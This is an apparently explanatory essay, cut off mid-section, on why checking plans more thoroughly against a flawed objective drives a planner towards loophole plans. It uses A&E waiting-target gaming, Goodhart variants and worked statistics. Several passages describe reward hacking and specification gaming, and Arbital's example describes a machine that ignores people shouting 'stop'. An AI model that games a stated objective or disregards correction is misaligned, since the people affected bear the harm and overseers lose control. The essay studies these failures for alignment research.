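# Why checking plans more carefully against a flawed objective does not fix the objective

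## How a planner weighs candidate plans and why more checking looks safe

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that works out what to do before any action is taken. The simplest design generates some candidate plans, estimates how well each would meet an objective, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The choice can be wrong because an estimate is inaccurate, or because the objective people wrote down differs from what they meant. Both faults occur in a case from hospital management.

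Accident and emergency departments in England have a target that 95% of patients should leave for a ward, another service or home within four hours of arriving. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the health service last met the target in 2013-14 and managed 74.9% in 2025-26. The target matters because long waits go with worse outcomes. In an official analysis cited in the audit, people who waited 12 hours or more were twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as people who waited two.

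Suppose a hospital asks a planner to cut its recorded waiting times, and scores each plan by how much it raises the share of patients with a recorded stay under four hours. The planner proposes two plans. One puts more senior doctors on duty during the busiest hours. The other keeps ambulances queuing outside until a bay is free, so that the clock starts later. Both raise the recorded share, but only the first gets patients treated sooner. Under the second, patients wait just as long, but the hospital's statistics leave out the time they spend in the ambulance.

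Hospitals came up with the second plan on their own. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?*, written a decade after the target came into force, lists queuing ambulances as one of the two most common ways to game the target. The other is to move patients to a ward set up alongside the department, which ends the four-hour count.

This case involves three quantities, labelled here with the letters used in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The intended value, V, is how good a plan is by the standard people meant to convey, which here is something like patients getting safe care sooner. The stated objective, T, is the standard people actually gave the planner, which here is the recorded four-hour share. The estimate, U, is the planner's current judgment of how well a plan scores on T.

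Every candidate plan therefore has three scores, and the planner chooses by U alone. T is how the recorded figure would actually change if the hospital adopted the plan, which may be unknown. V affects the choice only to the extent that T tracks it. The ambulance queue is a loophole plan, meaning that it scores low on V but high on T because the two differ. Its U could be high or low, depending on how much the planner has worked out about when the clock starts.

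### The bounded-search argument

People who worry about loophole plans often have much more extreme cases in mind than a queue of ambulances. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* hypothesizes that, for most objectives anyone might write down or teach, the highest-scoring plan lies at a "weird extreme" of the possible plans. In its standard example, a machine has the goal of producing smiles. Its highest-scoring plan is to fill the universe with molecule-sized smiley faces, because more faces fit when each one is smaller.

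One reply is that no real planner gets near the top score. The number of possible plans multiplies with every added step, and computing takes time and energy. A sensible program therefore chooses which plans to consider and for how long, and rules out most plans unexamined. On this view, it will settle for a decent, ordinary plan long before it reaches the smiley faces. The idea is old in economics. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes Herbert Simon's "satisficing" designs, which deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset aspiration level and then stop.

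Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that the variables in any realistic decision interact to produce a combinatorial explosion of possible outcomes, too many for any physical computer to evaluate. It would then be impossible to compute a complete utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is). Heylighen concludes that the familiar scenario in which very different goals lead a maximizing machine towards the same dangerous subgoals cannot arise.

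Arbital grants that the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents. *Extinction Risks from AI (2024)* examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal would end in human extinction in the limit of extreme optimisation. The hypothesis doesn't cover how much optimisation it would take to get a bad result. That is a separate, quantitative question, and limits on computing are directly relevant to it.

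But stopping early only limits how many plans the planner looks at, without sorting them by V. In an Arbital example, an agent has to fill a cauldron and will accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Pouring in four buckets of water passes the test, and so does flooding the room. Loopholes can also be easy to find. A tired manager could think of the ambulance queue, and so could a planner with a very small computing budget. Heylighen himself accepts that reward hacking, in which a trained system exploits a loophole in its reward, is a real problem. The argument from limited computing works against exotic plans, but it is much weaker against plans that are easy to find.

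New Zealand's emergency departments offer some evidence that people use loopholes more when the loopholes become easier to use. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals under a six-hour version of the target, which the government introduced in 2009. They looked at patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes. About a tenth of these should show exactly 360, the last minute that meets the target, but at one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. Staff at all four hospitals stopped the clock early or moved patients to short-stay units to avoid a breach. This gaming increased after the hospitals had made real improvements to their processes. Tenbensel and colleagues link the increase to gaming becoming easier, usually because a hospital had added or enlarged a short-stay unit and so had somewhere to move patients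 who were about to breach the target. Four hospitals run by people are thin evidence about software.

### Generating plans and checking them

"More thinking" can mean generating, which adds new candidates to the planner's list, or checking, which improves U for the plans already on the list without adding any.

The bounded-search argument is mostly about generating plans, because each new candidate is another chance for something bizarre to get onto the list. According to Arbital, when estimates are noisy, considering more options also increases the average error in the planner's estimate of the one it picks.

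Checking seems to have neither drawback, since it brings in no new plans and shrinks the noise. A numerical example from Arbital shows how much reducing noise can matter. Five actions are each worth 10, and the planner's estimates of them scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and the estimates of them have a standard deviation of 100. A planner that estimates each action once and takes the highest estimate will probably choose one of the bad five, because at least one of them is likely to be greatly overestimated. If it instead averages a hundred independent estimates of each action, the standard deviation for the bad five falls to 10, and it will hardly ever choose one of them.

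Hence a tempting policy: ration the generating, and let the planner check its existing candidates for as long as it likes. (In practice the line can blur, since a close look at a plan may suggest a variant of it. Same-objective scrutiny will mean checking in the strict sense, further work on existing candidates that only improves the estimate of T.)

### When another check is worth its cost

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how much checking a planner should do. It covers what to compute next and when to stop computing and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models (2024)* applies the theory to language models. It contrasts a driver swerving around an obstacle, who has no time to deliberate, with someone choosing a retirement investment, who would be foolish not to.

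Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968. In that year Matheson adapted the economic theory of the value of information to the problem, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a version for sequences of computations around 1990 and tried it on the board game Othello. The central quantity is the value of a computation. In its simplest form, which assumes that the planner will run at most one more check before acting, it is

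$$\text{value of check} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i^{\text{after}}\big] - \max_i U_i^{\text{now}} - c$$

Here $U_i$ is the estimate for plan $i$, $\max_i$ picks out the best estimate on the list, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the results the check might give, and $c$ is the cost of the check. (Hay and colleagues write the estimate as $\mu_i$ and use $U_i$ for the true utility, which is T here.) The formula takes the expected best estimate after the check, then subtracts the best estimate now and the cost. If the result is positive, the check is worth running.

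A planner using the one-step formula tends to stop too early because it looks only one check ahead. Changing its mind about a plan can take several checks, none of which would be worthwhile alone. *Learning to select computations (2017)* gives Russell and Wefald's full definition, which accounts for the whole best sequence of further computations and all the resources it uses. Under this definition, the planner acts when no computation has positive value. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another check, the optimal policy also keeps computing.

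The formula also shows why checking looks safe. If we ignore the resources a check uses, and the planner's estimates are expected values under its own beliefs, then the planner expects its best estimate after a check to be at least as high as its best estimate now, because it can always keep the plan it already preferred.

The hospital case shows what "help" means here. T is the number of percentage points a plan adds to the recorded four-hour share. Suppose the planner knows that the rota would add 6 points. It doesn't know how much the ambulance queue would add, because it has not worked out when the hospital's software starts the clock. The queue would add 10 points if the clock starts when staff take over the patient, and nothing if it starts when the ambulance arrives. The planner thinks the two are equally likely, so U for the queue is 5. It could find out by reading the software's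 rules, but it counts the effort as a loss of half a point. All these numbers are invented.

If the planner acts now, it picks the rota, which it estimates is worth 6. If it reads the rules first, half the time it learns that the queue is worth 10 and switches, and half the time it learns that the queue is worth nothing and stays with the rota. The expected best estimate after the check is 8. The value of the check is 8 − 6 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, so the planner should read the rules.

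Every term in that sum is in units of T. The 8 and the 6 are points of recorded performance, and the cost has to be in the same units before anyone can subtract it. The patient in the back of the ambulance appears nowhere. To see how completely V is missing, change one number and let the rota add only 4 points:

| | Rota adds 6 points | Rota adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate now | 6 (rota) | 5 (ambulance queue) |
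| Expected best estimate after the check | 8 | 7 |
| Cost of the check | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the check | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of choosing the queue without the check | 0% | 100% |
| Chance of choosing the queue with the check | 50% | 50% |

The check has the same value in both columns but opposite effects on patients. It raises the chance that the planner chooses the ambulance queue from zero to one half with the stronger rota, and lowers it from one to one half with the weaker rota. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether checking tends to favour loophole plans. We also need an argument about how T and V are related across the candidates.

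The theory also helps identify which plans are worth checking. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one plan is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 with equal odds, another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and checking either one reduces the final payoff by 0.2. A third option has a known value. When that known value is low, the best plan to check is the one with the worse average. A good result for that plan would change the decision, whereas the plan with the better average would be chosen whatever its own check showed. A planner that follows this rule will check an unpromising, uncertain plan that might score very well on T, and a half-understood loophole can be such a plan.

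There is also a limit on how long the checking pays. The expected number of checks under the best policy, Hay and colleagues prove, is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one check. When the rota adds 6 points, knowing everything about T would be worth 2 points on average, so at half a point per check the planner should expect to run no more than four. Make checks ten times cheaper and the ceiling rises to forty. (The ceiling holds only on average. The same paper gives a case in which the best policy can, with some small probability, go on computing past any number one cares to name.)

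A planner with limited computing power does stop searching, as the bounded-search argument supposes, but when it stops depends on the price of computing and on how uncertain it still is about T. Faster hardware therefore changes the stopping point. V has no effect on it unless the planner has a separate reason to check the objective itself.

Suppose checks take almost no effort and the hospital's planner runs every one available. It reads the software's rules, simulates a month of ambulance arrivals, and repeats the simulation until the result stops changing. It confirms that the clock starts at handover and that the queue is worth 10 points, to within a rounding error. Which errors has this checking removed, and which remain?

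## Random error, biased estimates and a misspecified objective

The checking has removed every error about T and left the difference between T and V untouched.

The gap between the estimate and the intended value is a sum of three errors:

$$U - V = \underbrace{(U - \bar U)}_{\text{random error}} + \underbrace{(\bar U - T)}_{\text{estimator bias}} + \underbrace{(T - V)}_{\text{misspecification}}$$

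Here $\bar U$ is the average estimate the planner would get for a plan if it repeated the same method of checking forever. The inner terms cancel, so the equation holds for any plan and any method, provided T and V share a scale. In the hospital example, V can be the number of percentage points by which a plan raises the share of patients who really leave within four hours of arriving.

Suppose the planner had tested the queue on a simulator built only from winter arrivals, when more ambulances turn up. One run gives 15 points and the average over many runs is 13, while T is 10 and V is 0. (These numbers are invented too.) The estimate is then 15 points too high by the intended standard, made up as follows:

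| | Size | If the planner repeats the same check | If it uses a better method of estimating T | If it knows T exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 2 | Shrinks | May shrink | Gone |
| Estimator bias | 3 | Stays | Shrinks | Gone |
| Misspecification | 10 | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Averaging independent runs divides the typical random error by the square root of the number of runs, so four runs halve it. With more runs, the estimate settles at 13. Simulating the whole year lowers it to 10, and it stays at 10 however much more work the planner does on T.

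Formal mathematics comes close to a pure case of misspecification. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. The paper cites an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, including vacuous statements that inflate scores. Running Lean again on a proof of a vacuous statement gives the same correct verdict, that the proof establishes the statement as written.

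### Where the notation comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced T to answer the suggestion that a machine could treat U as an estimate of V, so that U moves closer to V as the machine learns more. The reply on Arbital is that the designers still have to define "an estimate of V", and they may get the definition, which is T, wrong. Learning brings U closer to T and gradually eliminates the cases where U is higher than T, but it does not correct the cases where T is higher than V.

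In Arbital's illustration, designers define human values by reference to human brains. The early machine knows little about brains, so it treats spoken warnings as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in full detail and works out that feeding people heroin is the best outcome under the definition. People shout "stop", but this no longer changes its estimate, because it has nothing left to learn about T. The definition was wrong from the start, but the machine's early uncertainty had kept it away from the bad outcome.

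Arbital treats the gap between U and T as one error. Splitting it into random error and estimator bias matters here because repeating checks reduces only the random error, so a planner that does nothing else never reaches T.

### Measurement error, reliability and validity

The distinction between random and systematic error is standard in metrology, the science of measurement. The field's international vocabulary, available online as the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)'s *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, defines random error as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Random error is measured relative to the average of infinitely many replicates, and systematic error is the rest of the total error.

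Random error and bias both describe errors relative to the measurand, the quantity someone has set out to measure. Neither term covers choosing the wrong quantity, as when a flawless thermometer records the temperature of the wrong room. The vocabulary also has an entry for definitional uncertainty, which arises when the description of the measurand leaves details open. That doesn't cover a misspecified objective either, because an objective can be precise and still be the wrong one.

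Psychologists who design tests instead distinguish reliability from validity. A test is reliable if people get consistent scores when they take it again, and valid if the scores measure what the testers mean to measure. Measuring head circumference with a tape gives almost the same figure every time, so it is very reliable, but it has poor validity as a test of intelligence. Classical test theory defines a person's "true score" as their average score over endless repetitions of the test, which corresponds to $\bar U$, not T. Any stable bias is therefore part of the true score, and poor validity can come from estimator bias or misspecification.

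The theory also shows how far repetition can help. If random errors are unrelated to V, then across a list of plans

$$\text{corr}(U, V) = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times \text{corr}(\bar U, V)$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in U that comes from differences in $\bar U$. Say $\bar U$ and V have a correlation of 0.6. With a reliability of 0.5, U and V have a correlation of 0.42. Averaging four checks raises the reliability to 0.8 and the correlation to 0.54, and no number of checks will take it past 0.6. So repetition does make U a better guide to V across the list as a whole. The planner, however, picks a single plan from the top of the list, and errors are not spread evenly there.

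### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, too high. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates are independent and unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, a planner who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 15 options, the average overestimate is 1.74, according to *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022).

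The curse weakens as real differences between the options grow relative to the noise. In a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, a planner choosing among three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When the options are three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07. A planner can move from the first case to the second by averaging nine independent checks of each option, which cuts the noise to a third.

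An inflated estimate can still lead to a good choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, identifies the problem as the over-optimistic forecast rather than the decision. If every estimate is equally noisy and the planner knows nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Uneven noise changes that, as it did for Arbital's ten actions. Five are good (worth 10, with noise of 2) and five are bad (worth −20, with noise of 100). If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate averages about 12 among the good actions and about 96 among the bad ones. With one check per action, the planner picks a bad action roughly nine times in ten, with an estimated payoff of around 100 and an actual payoff of −20.

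Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of what such options are usually worth. For bell-curve errors with no estimator bias, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat U = wU + (1-w)m, \qquad w = \frac{s_T^2}{s_T^2 + s_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $m$ is the average value of such options, $s_T$ is the spread of their true values and $s_\varepsilon$ is the noise in the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the more the formula pulls it towards the average. Suppose such actions average 0, with a spread of 20. The bad action's estimate of 96 falls to about 4, the good action's estimate of 12 hardly moves, and the planner chooses correctly.

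An objection on Arbital is that the remedy assumes the prior and the noise levels are right, and a wide search will tend to find the places where they are wrong. Some corrections tolerate a fair amount of error in their assumptions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

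But even a perfect correction would only recover T. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explainer on Smith and Winkler's paper, defines an option's "true" expected value as the one you would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Here, that value would still be measured by the recorded four-hour share. Once the planner knows the ambulance queue is worth 10 on that measure, the noise is zero, $w$ is 1, and the formula leaves the score at 10. Correcting towards V would require a different kind of data, such as records of how patients fared under earlier plans.

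Even separating estimator bias from selection effects requires data on outcomes. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used data on 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion. To isolate the bias, they looked at 131 contracts with only one bidder, where there was no selection among bids. They attribute about 67% of the overrun to selecting low bids and about 24% to systematic bias, although the uncertainty range for the bias runs from 0 to 45%. These data cover only what the roads cost, so they can't be used to judge whether the roads were needed.

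Bias and random error can also offset each other. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with ten options whose estimates are 2 points too high but otherwise accurate, and ten whose estimates are almost unbiased but very noisy. Removing the bias lowers the scores of the accurate group, so a noisy option is chosen more often and the average choice gets worse.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

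- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. The optimizer's curse is an example.
- **Extremal:** the measure and the goal come apart at extreme values. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Causal:** someone changes the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, as the ambulance queue does.
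- **Adversarial:** another party with its own aims exploits the measure, as a hospital manager might when facing a national target.

These categories describe how selection or intervention makes a measure fail, and they don't correspond one to one with the three errors. The wind gauge is a biased estimator, and a better gauge would fix that. If the relation between wind speed and damage changed in a hurricane, even a perfect gauge would be a poor guide to damage, and an objective based on wind speed would be misspecified. A regressional effect can likewise come from noise, which repetition removes, or from fixed quirks in how T ranks plans, which repetition doesn't remove.

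### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a planner designs a walking robot in a simulator with a bug. When a leg sinks slightly into the floor, the simulator pushes it back out and wrongly adds energy, which the best-scoring design uses to fly across the room. The bug is estimator bias if the stated objective is the distance a real robot would cover, and a better simulator would remove it. But if the stated objective is the distance covered in this simulator, the score is exactly right and the bug is a misspecification.

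Even with the same code, a planner estimating real distance would treat a bug report as evidence and lower the design's score, while a planner scoring simulated distance would have no reason to change the score.

Gupta and Joshi encounter the same dependence when they define errors in automatic marking. They start from the reward that the designer intends, usually a correct final answer, and remark that this is "already a choice". If the designer wanted valid reasoning, the marker should have rejected a right answer reached through faulty steps. Whether accepting it counts as estimator bias or misspecification depends on what the designer specified. A marker that checks only final answers is a biased estimator if the instruction was to reward valid reasoning, but if the instruction was to reward correct answers, the marker implements it correctly and the error is in the instruction.

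How to classify a reviewer's stable preference for long answers also depends on T. The preference is estimator bias if T is the quality of the answer, and misspecification if T is this reviewer's score. Whether an error counts as random or as bias can also depend on how the check is repeated. Asking the same reviewer again never averages the preference out. If a new reviewer is drawn from a pool each time, individual preferences become random error, and only the preference that the pool shares remains as bias.

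If an instruction is ambiguous, T may not be settled. A manager who asks the planner to "cut waiting times" has not said whether waiting starts at arrival or at handover. If T is defined as whatever the manager meant, a wrong guess is an error about T, and asking the manager is a better way to estimate it. Misspecification is still possible, even though this definition seems to rule it out, because the planner needs some procedure for finding out what the manager meant, perhaps a form with two boxes to tick. Once the planner treats the answer on the form as final, that answer becomes its objective, which will be wrong if the manager ticked the wrong box.

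A loophole plan with a very uncertain score contains more than one error at once. Before the hospital's planner read the software's rules, it put the ambulance queue at 5 points, halfway between 0 and 10. That was a reasonable guess, and guesses like it might be right on average over many plans. For this plan, though, repeating the same reasoning would have given 5 every time, so under the definitions the shortfall of 5 is estimator bias. It partly cancelled the misspecification:

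$$U - V = 0 + (-5) + 10 = 5$$

Reading the rules removed the planner's −5-point error about T but doubled the gap between its estimate and the intended value from 5 to 10.

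## The argument that more checking makes loophole plans easier to select

Reading the software's rules moved the planner to the ambulance queue because the queue really does beat the rota on recorded waits. What checking does to a loophole plan therefore depends on how the plan would rank if the planner made no errors about T. The general argument has to assume something about that ranking, and it does so in the last of its four premises:

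1. The planner picks the candidate with the highest estimate.
2. With enough checks, the planner's estimate for every candidate comes as close to T as anyone likes.
3. The checks do not change T.
4. One candidate is a loophole plan, and its T is higher than the T of every sound candidate, meaning every candidate that is good by V.

The conclusion is that, as the checking increases, the probability that the planner picks the loophole plan rises towards one. (If the list holds several such plans, the conclusion applies to the one with the highest T.)

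The queue adds 10 points to the recorded share and the rota adds 6. Once both estimates are less than 2 points from the truth, the queue's estimate is above 8 and the rota's is below 8, so the planner picks the queue. On a longer list, the planner picks the loophole plan if every estimate is off by less than half that plan's lead over the runner-up. For any finite list, the probability of this approaches 1 as the number of checks grows, while T does not change.

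The argument uses V only in premise 4, to label the winner a loophole plan. If that label is changed to "best plan", the argument becomes a standard result in favour of checking. The result belongs to ranking and selection, a branch of statistics that *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) traces to comparisons of crop yields and drug treatments around 1950. In this field, a procedure makes a "correct selection" when it picks the alternative with the highest true mean, and it is consistent if its pick converges on that alternative as the sampling budget grows without limit. When the samples are checks of T, picking the ambulance queue counts as a correct selection.

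### What the premises assume

Premise 2 requires more than repeating the same check, which only moves the estimate toward $\bar U$, the long-run average for that method of checking. Repetition does help. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which of two attempts at a computing task had succeeded, and its accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.4% with sixteen. But *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) compared a language model's marks for students' music analyses with teachers' marks and found that combining repeated runs did not correct the severity of one prompting method or the leniency of another.

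If the planner can only repeat a biased check, a version of the argument still holds with $\bar U$ in place of T. As it repeats the check, the planner becomes increasingly certain to pick the plan that the method rates highest on average. That could be a loophole plan, or just one that the method overrates.

Simulation researchers know this second possibility well. Wu and Zhou (2017), in *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty*, consider an engineer who compares designs on a simulator after estimating its inputs, such as customer demand, from limited data. If the estimates are wrong in a way that makes an inferior design score highest, the engineer will select that design even with unlimited simulation runs. Collecting more demand data can fix this, because the error is about T.

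Premise 2 also applies to every candidate on the list. Many efficient procedures stop sampling a candidate once it falls far enough behind. If a planner does this too early, a few unlucky checks could lead it to discard the plan that scores highest on T and never detect the error.

Premise 3 is true by definition when every check uses the same objective. It would be false if someone read the results of the checks, noticed the ambulances and rewrote the objective.

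Most of the argument's weight rests on premise 4. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on training with imperfect rewards, gives a similar condition for reward hacking. In its notation, $r_P$ is the reward used in training and $y_\star$ is the output that is truly best. Trouble can arise when some bad output has

$$r_P(y_{\text{bad}}) > r_P(y_\star)$$

Premise 4 is stricter because it requires the loophole plan to outscore every sound plan on T, not only the best one. Suppose the best plan by V scores 6 on T, a loophole plan scores 10, and another sound plan, worse by V, scores 12. The loophole plan outscores the best plan, but a planner that checks thoroughly will choose the plan that scores 12.

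It is an open question how often premise 4 holds. In Arbital's rough picture, the objective has many local peaks, and the one that matches what people wanted is far below the highest. The same entry says that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. If a sound plan has the highest T, more checking makes the loophole plan less likely to be selected.

Premise 1 describes an ordinary maximizer. The argument needs this premise because a planner that picked at random among plans above a threshold would not converge on the top scorer. The planner doesn't have to know that it is exploiting anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about three ways of optimizing an AI system's output: training the model, selecting among its answers and rewriting its prompts. The method only has to be able to produce the flawed behaviour and favour it.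 A planner that selects from a list can favour a loophole plan simply because the plan is on the list and scores well.

### Three claims of different strength

Someone who warns that checking won't cure a bad objective could be making any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that checking removes other errors but leaves the misspecification in place, until it is the only error left, as happened with the ambulance queue. This claim requires only premises 2 and 3, and it holds even for a program that scores plans and leaves the choice to someone else.

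The stronger claim that checking makes the planner pick loophole plans more reliably requires all four premises. Even then, they guarantee only what the probability of picking a loophole plan approaches after many checks, and a particular extra check can lower it. Suppose the planner already knows that a loophole plan has a T of 2. The only alternative is a sound plan with a T of 1, and each check of that plan gives 0 with 90% probability and 10 with 10% probability, so the checks are right on average. After one check, the planner picks the loophole plan 90% of the time. After two, it does so only 81% of the time, because a single reading of 10 lifts the average to at least 5. After hundreds of checks, the average settles near 1 and the planner nearly always picks the loophole plan.

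The strongest claim is that checking makes outcomes worse overall. The four premises don't establish this, because they leave open how bad the loophole plan is. Checking also helps the planner choose among the other plans, so outcomes get worse only if the V lost by picking the loophole plan more often exceeds the V gained from those better choices.

### A worked example

For example, a planner might choose among 101 plans. A hundred are sound, with T = V = 1, and one is a loophole plan with T = 2 and V = −10. Each check of a plan returns its T plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. The planner checks every plan $n$ times, averages the results, and picks the plan with the highest average.

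Averaging cuts the noise to $4/\sqrt n$. Suppose the error in the loophole plan's average is $z$ standard deviations, so that its estimate is $2 + 4z/\sqrt n$. A sound plan scores below that if its own error is less than $z + \sqrt n/4$ standard deviations. This happens with probability $\Phi(z + \sqrt n/4)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. All hundred sound plans have to score lower, which raises the probability to the hundredth power. Weighting by how likely each $z$ is, with $\varphi$ for the height of the bell curve, gives the chance that the planner picks the loophole plan:

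$$p_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\Phi\!\left(z + \tfrac{\sqrt n}{4}\right)^{100} dz$$

The average T of the chosen plan is then $1 + p_n$, and its average V is $1 - 11p_n$.

The last column of the table replaces the loophole plan with an equally harmful one (V = −10) that has a T of 0.

| Checks per plan | Noise left | Chance of picking the loophole plan | Average T | Average V | Chance of picking a bad plan with T = 0 instead |
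|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.02 | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1 | 8.2% | 1.08 | 0.1 | 0.05% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 32% | 1.32 | −2.5 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 50% | 1.50 | −4.5 | Almost 0 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 91% | 1.91 | −9.1 | Almost 0 |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | Almost 100% | 2.00 | −10.0 | Almost 0 |

The integral is a special case of a formula for the probability of a correct selection, which Jacobovic and Zuk (2017) derive in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations*. They note that this probability never falls as the number of samples grows, and that it tends to one. So with bell-curve noise and equal checking, each extra round of checks makes the planner more likely to pick the loophole plan.

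With one check per plan, the planner's choice is nearly random. No plan on the list has a T above 2, but the highest of the 101 estimates averages about 11, almost entirely because of noise. A random choice would pick the loophole plan about 1% of the time, and one check per plan raises that only to 1.8%. The loophole plan's one-point lead is small compared with noise of 4, so the planner usually picks one of the other 100 plans because at least one of them is likely to get a higher estimate by chance.

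Averaging $n$ checks has the same effect on the choice as multiplying every difference in T by $\sqrt n$ while keeping the noise fixed. With 1,600 checks, the loophole plan's 1-point lead is equivalent to a 40-point lead with the noise still at 4. The bad plan in the last column starts 1 point behind the sound plans, which becomes equivalent to being 40 points behind. Both plans do the same harm to patients, or whoever V is about, but more checking makes the planner more likely to choose the loophole plan and less likely to choose the bad plan because the first has a T of 2 and the second a T of 0.

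The optimizer's curse disappears as the number of checks grows. After one check, the planner overestimates the T of its chosen plan by about 10 points on average. After 1,600, it correctly estimates the loophole plan's T at 2.0. Someone who compared forecasts with results on the stated objective would see the planner improve with every round, while the average V fell from 0.8 to −10. Smith and Winkler's correction would not change any of these choices, because every plan has the same noise and prior, so the correction leaves the order of the estimates unchanged.

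### How much checking it takes

A designer might want a 95% chance of finding the plan with the highest T whenever that plan leads by at least one point. The oldest procedure in ranking and selection, which Robert Bechhofer published in 1954, gives the number of samples needed for this kind of guarantee. For this list, it requires about 300 checks per plan. Because the loophole plan has the highest T, those checks would give the designer a 95% chance of selecting it.

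Hong and colleagues also describe what Bechhofer called the least favourable configuration, in which the best alternative is hardest to find. Every rival trails the leader by the same amount, the smallest difference worth detecting. The hundred sound plans trail the loophole plan in this way. If some of them scored lower on T, the planner would need fewer checks to select the loophole plan.

For very long lists, the number of checks needed is roughly

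$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\ln(k-1)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in one check, $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage and $k$ is the number of plans. Jacobovic and Zuk credit this result to Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund. Here it gives 147, and at 147 checks the planner picks the loophole plan about 69% of the time. The formula is more useful for seeing what drives the number. Halving the loophole plan's lead quadruples the checking required, so a loophole that barely beats the sound plans can stay hidden for a long time. If it only ties with them on T, no amount of checking will make the planner favour it.

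The length of the list matters far less, because the number of checks needed grows with the logarithm of that length. With 100 sound plans, the loophole plan has an even chance of being selected at 100 checks. With 1,000 it takes about 170 checks, and with 10,000 about 240. Adding more sound plans therefore gives little protection against a planner that can check them all.

Limiting the number of candidates while leaving checking unlimited doesn't help either, once a loophole plan is among them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), like Arbital, warns that a longer list makes an overrated winner more likely. But in the worked example the list stays at 101 plans, and the chance of picking the loophole plan still rises from 1.8% to almost 100% as checking increases.

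### When outcomes get worse

In the example, even one check per plan lowers the average V, from 0.89 when one of the 101 plans is picked at random to 0.80. The average drops below zero at around 18 checks.

That result depends on how the example pairs misspecification with harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats a proxy score as the true value plus an error. If the error is statistically independent of the true value, selecting for a high score does no worse on average than choosing at random, though it may do no better when extreme errors are common enough. In the example the two are not independent, because the only plan whose T overstates its V is also the only plan with a terrible V. The same could be true of a hospital that games its figures, if gaming makes care worse as well as making the figures look better.

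The size of the loss matters too. If the loophole plan had a V of 0.9, unlimited checking would lower V by 0.1, and a small improvement elsewhere on the list could make up for it. But the hundred sound plans are identical, so checking can't improve the choice among them.

If we add fifty plainly bad plans, each with T = 0 and V = −10, more checking helps at first because it makes the planner less likely to pick them. With one check per plan, the planner picks one of these fifty about 20% of the time, and the average V is −1.4. With 16 checks, it picks one of them only about 2% of the time, and the average V improves to −0.1, even though the chance of picking the loophole plan has risen to 8%. With 64 checks, it almost never picks one of the fifty, but it picks the loophole plan about a third of the time, and the average V falls to −2.5.

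## Objections, and cases where more checking helps

A critic could fairly call the lists in that example rigged, because every one includes a plan with the highest T and a terrible V. In many everyday choices, the plan that scores best on a rough measure is also one of the better plans. For example, a hospital whose recorded waits fall fastest may have put more doctors on duty.

### When high scores go with high value

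Suppose V and T jointly follow a bell curve across the candidates, with a positive correlation. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which credits the point to Eric Neyman, considers what happens as someone selects plans with ever higher T. The average V rises in a straight line:

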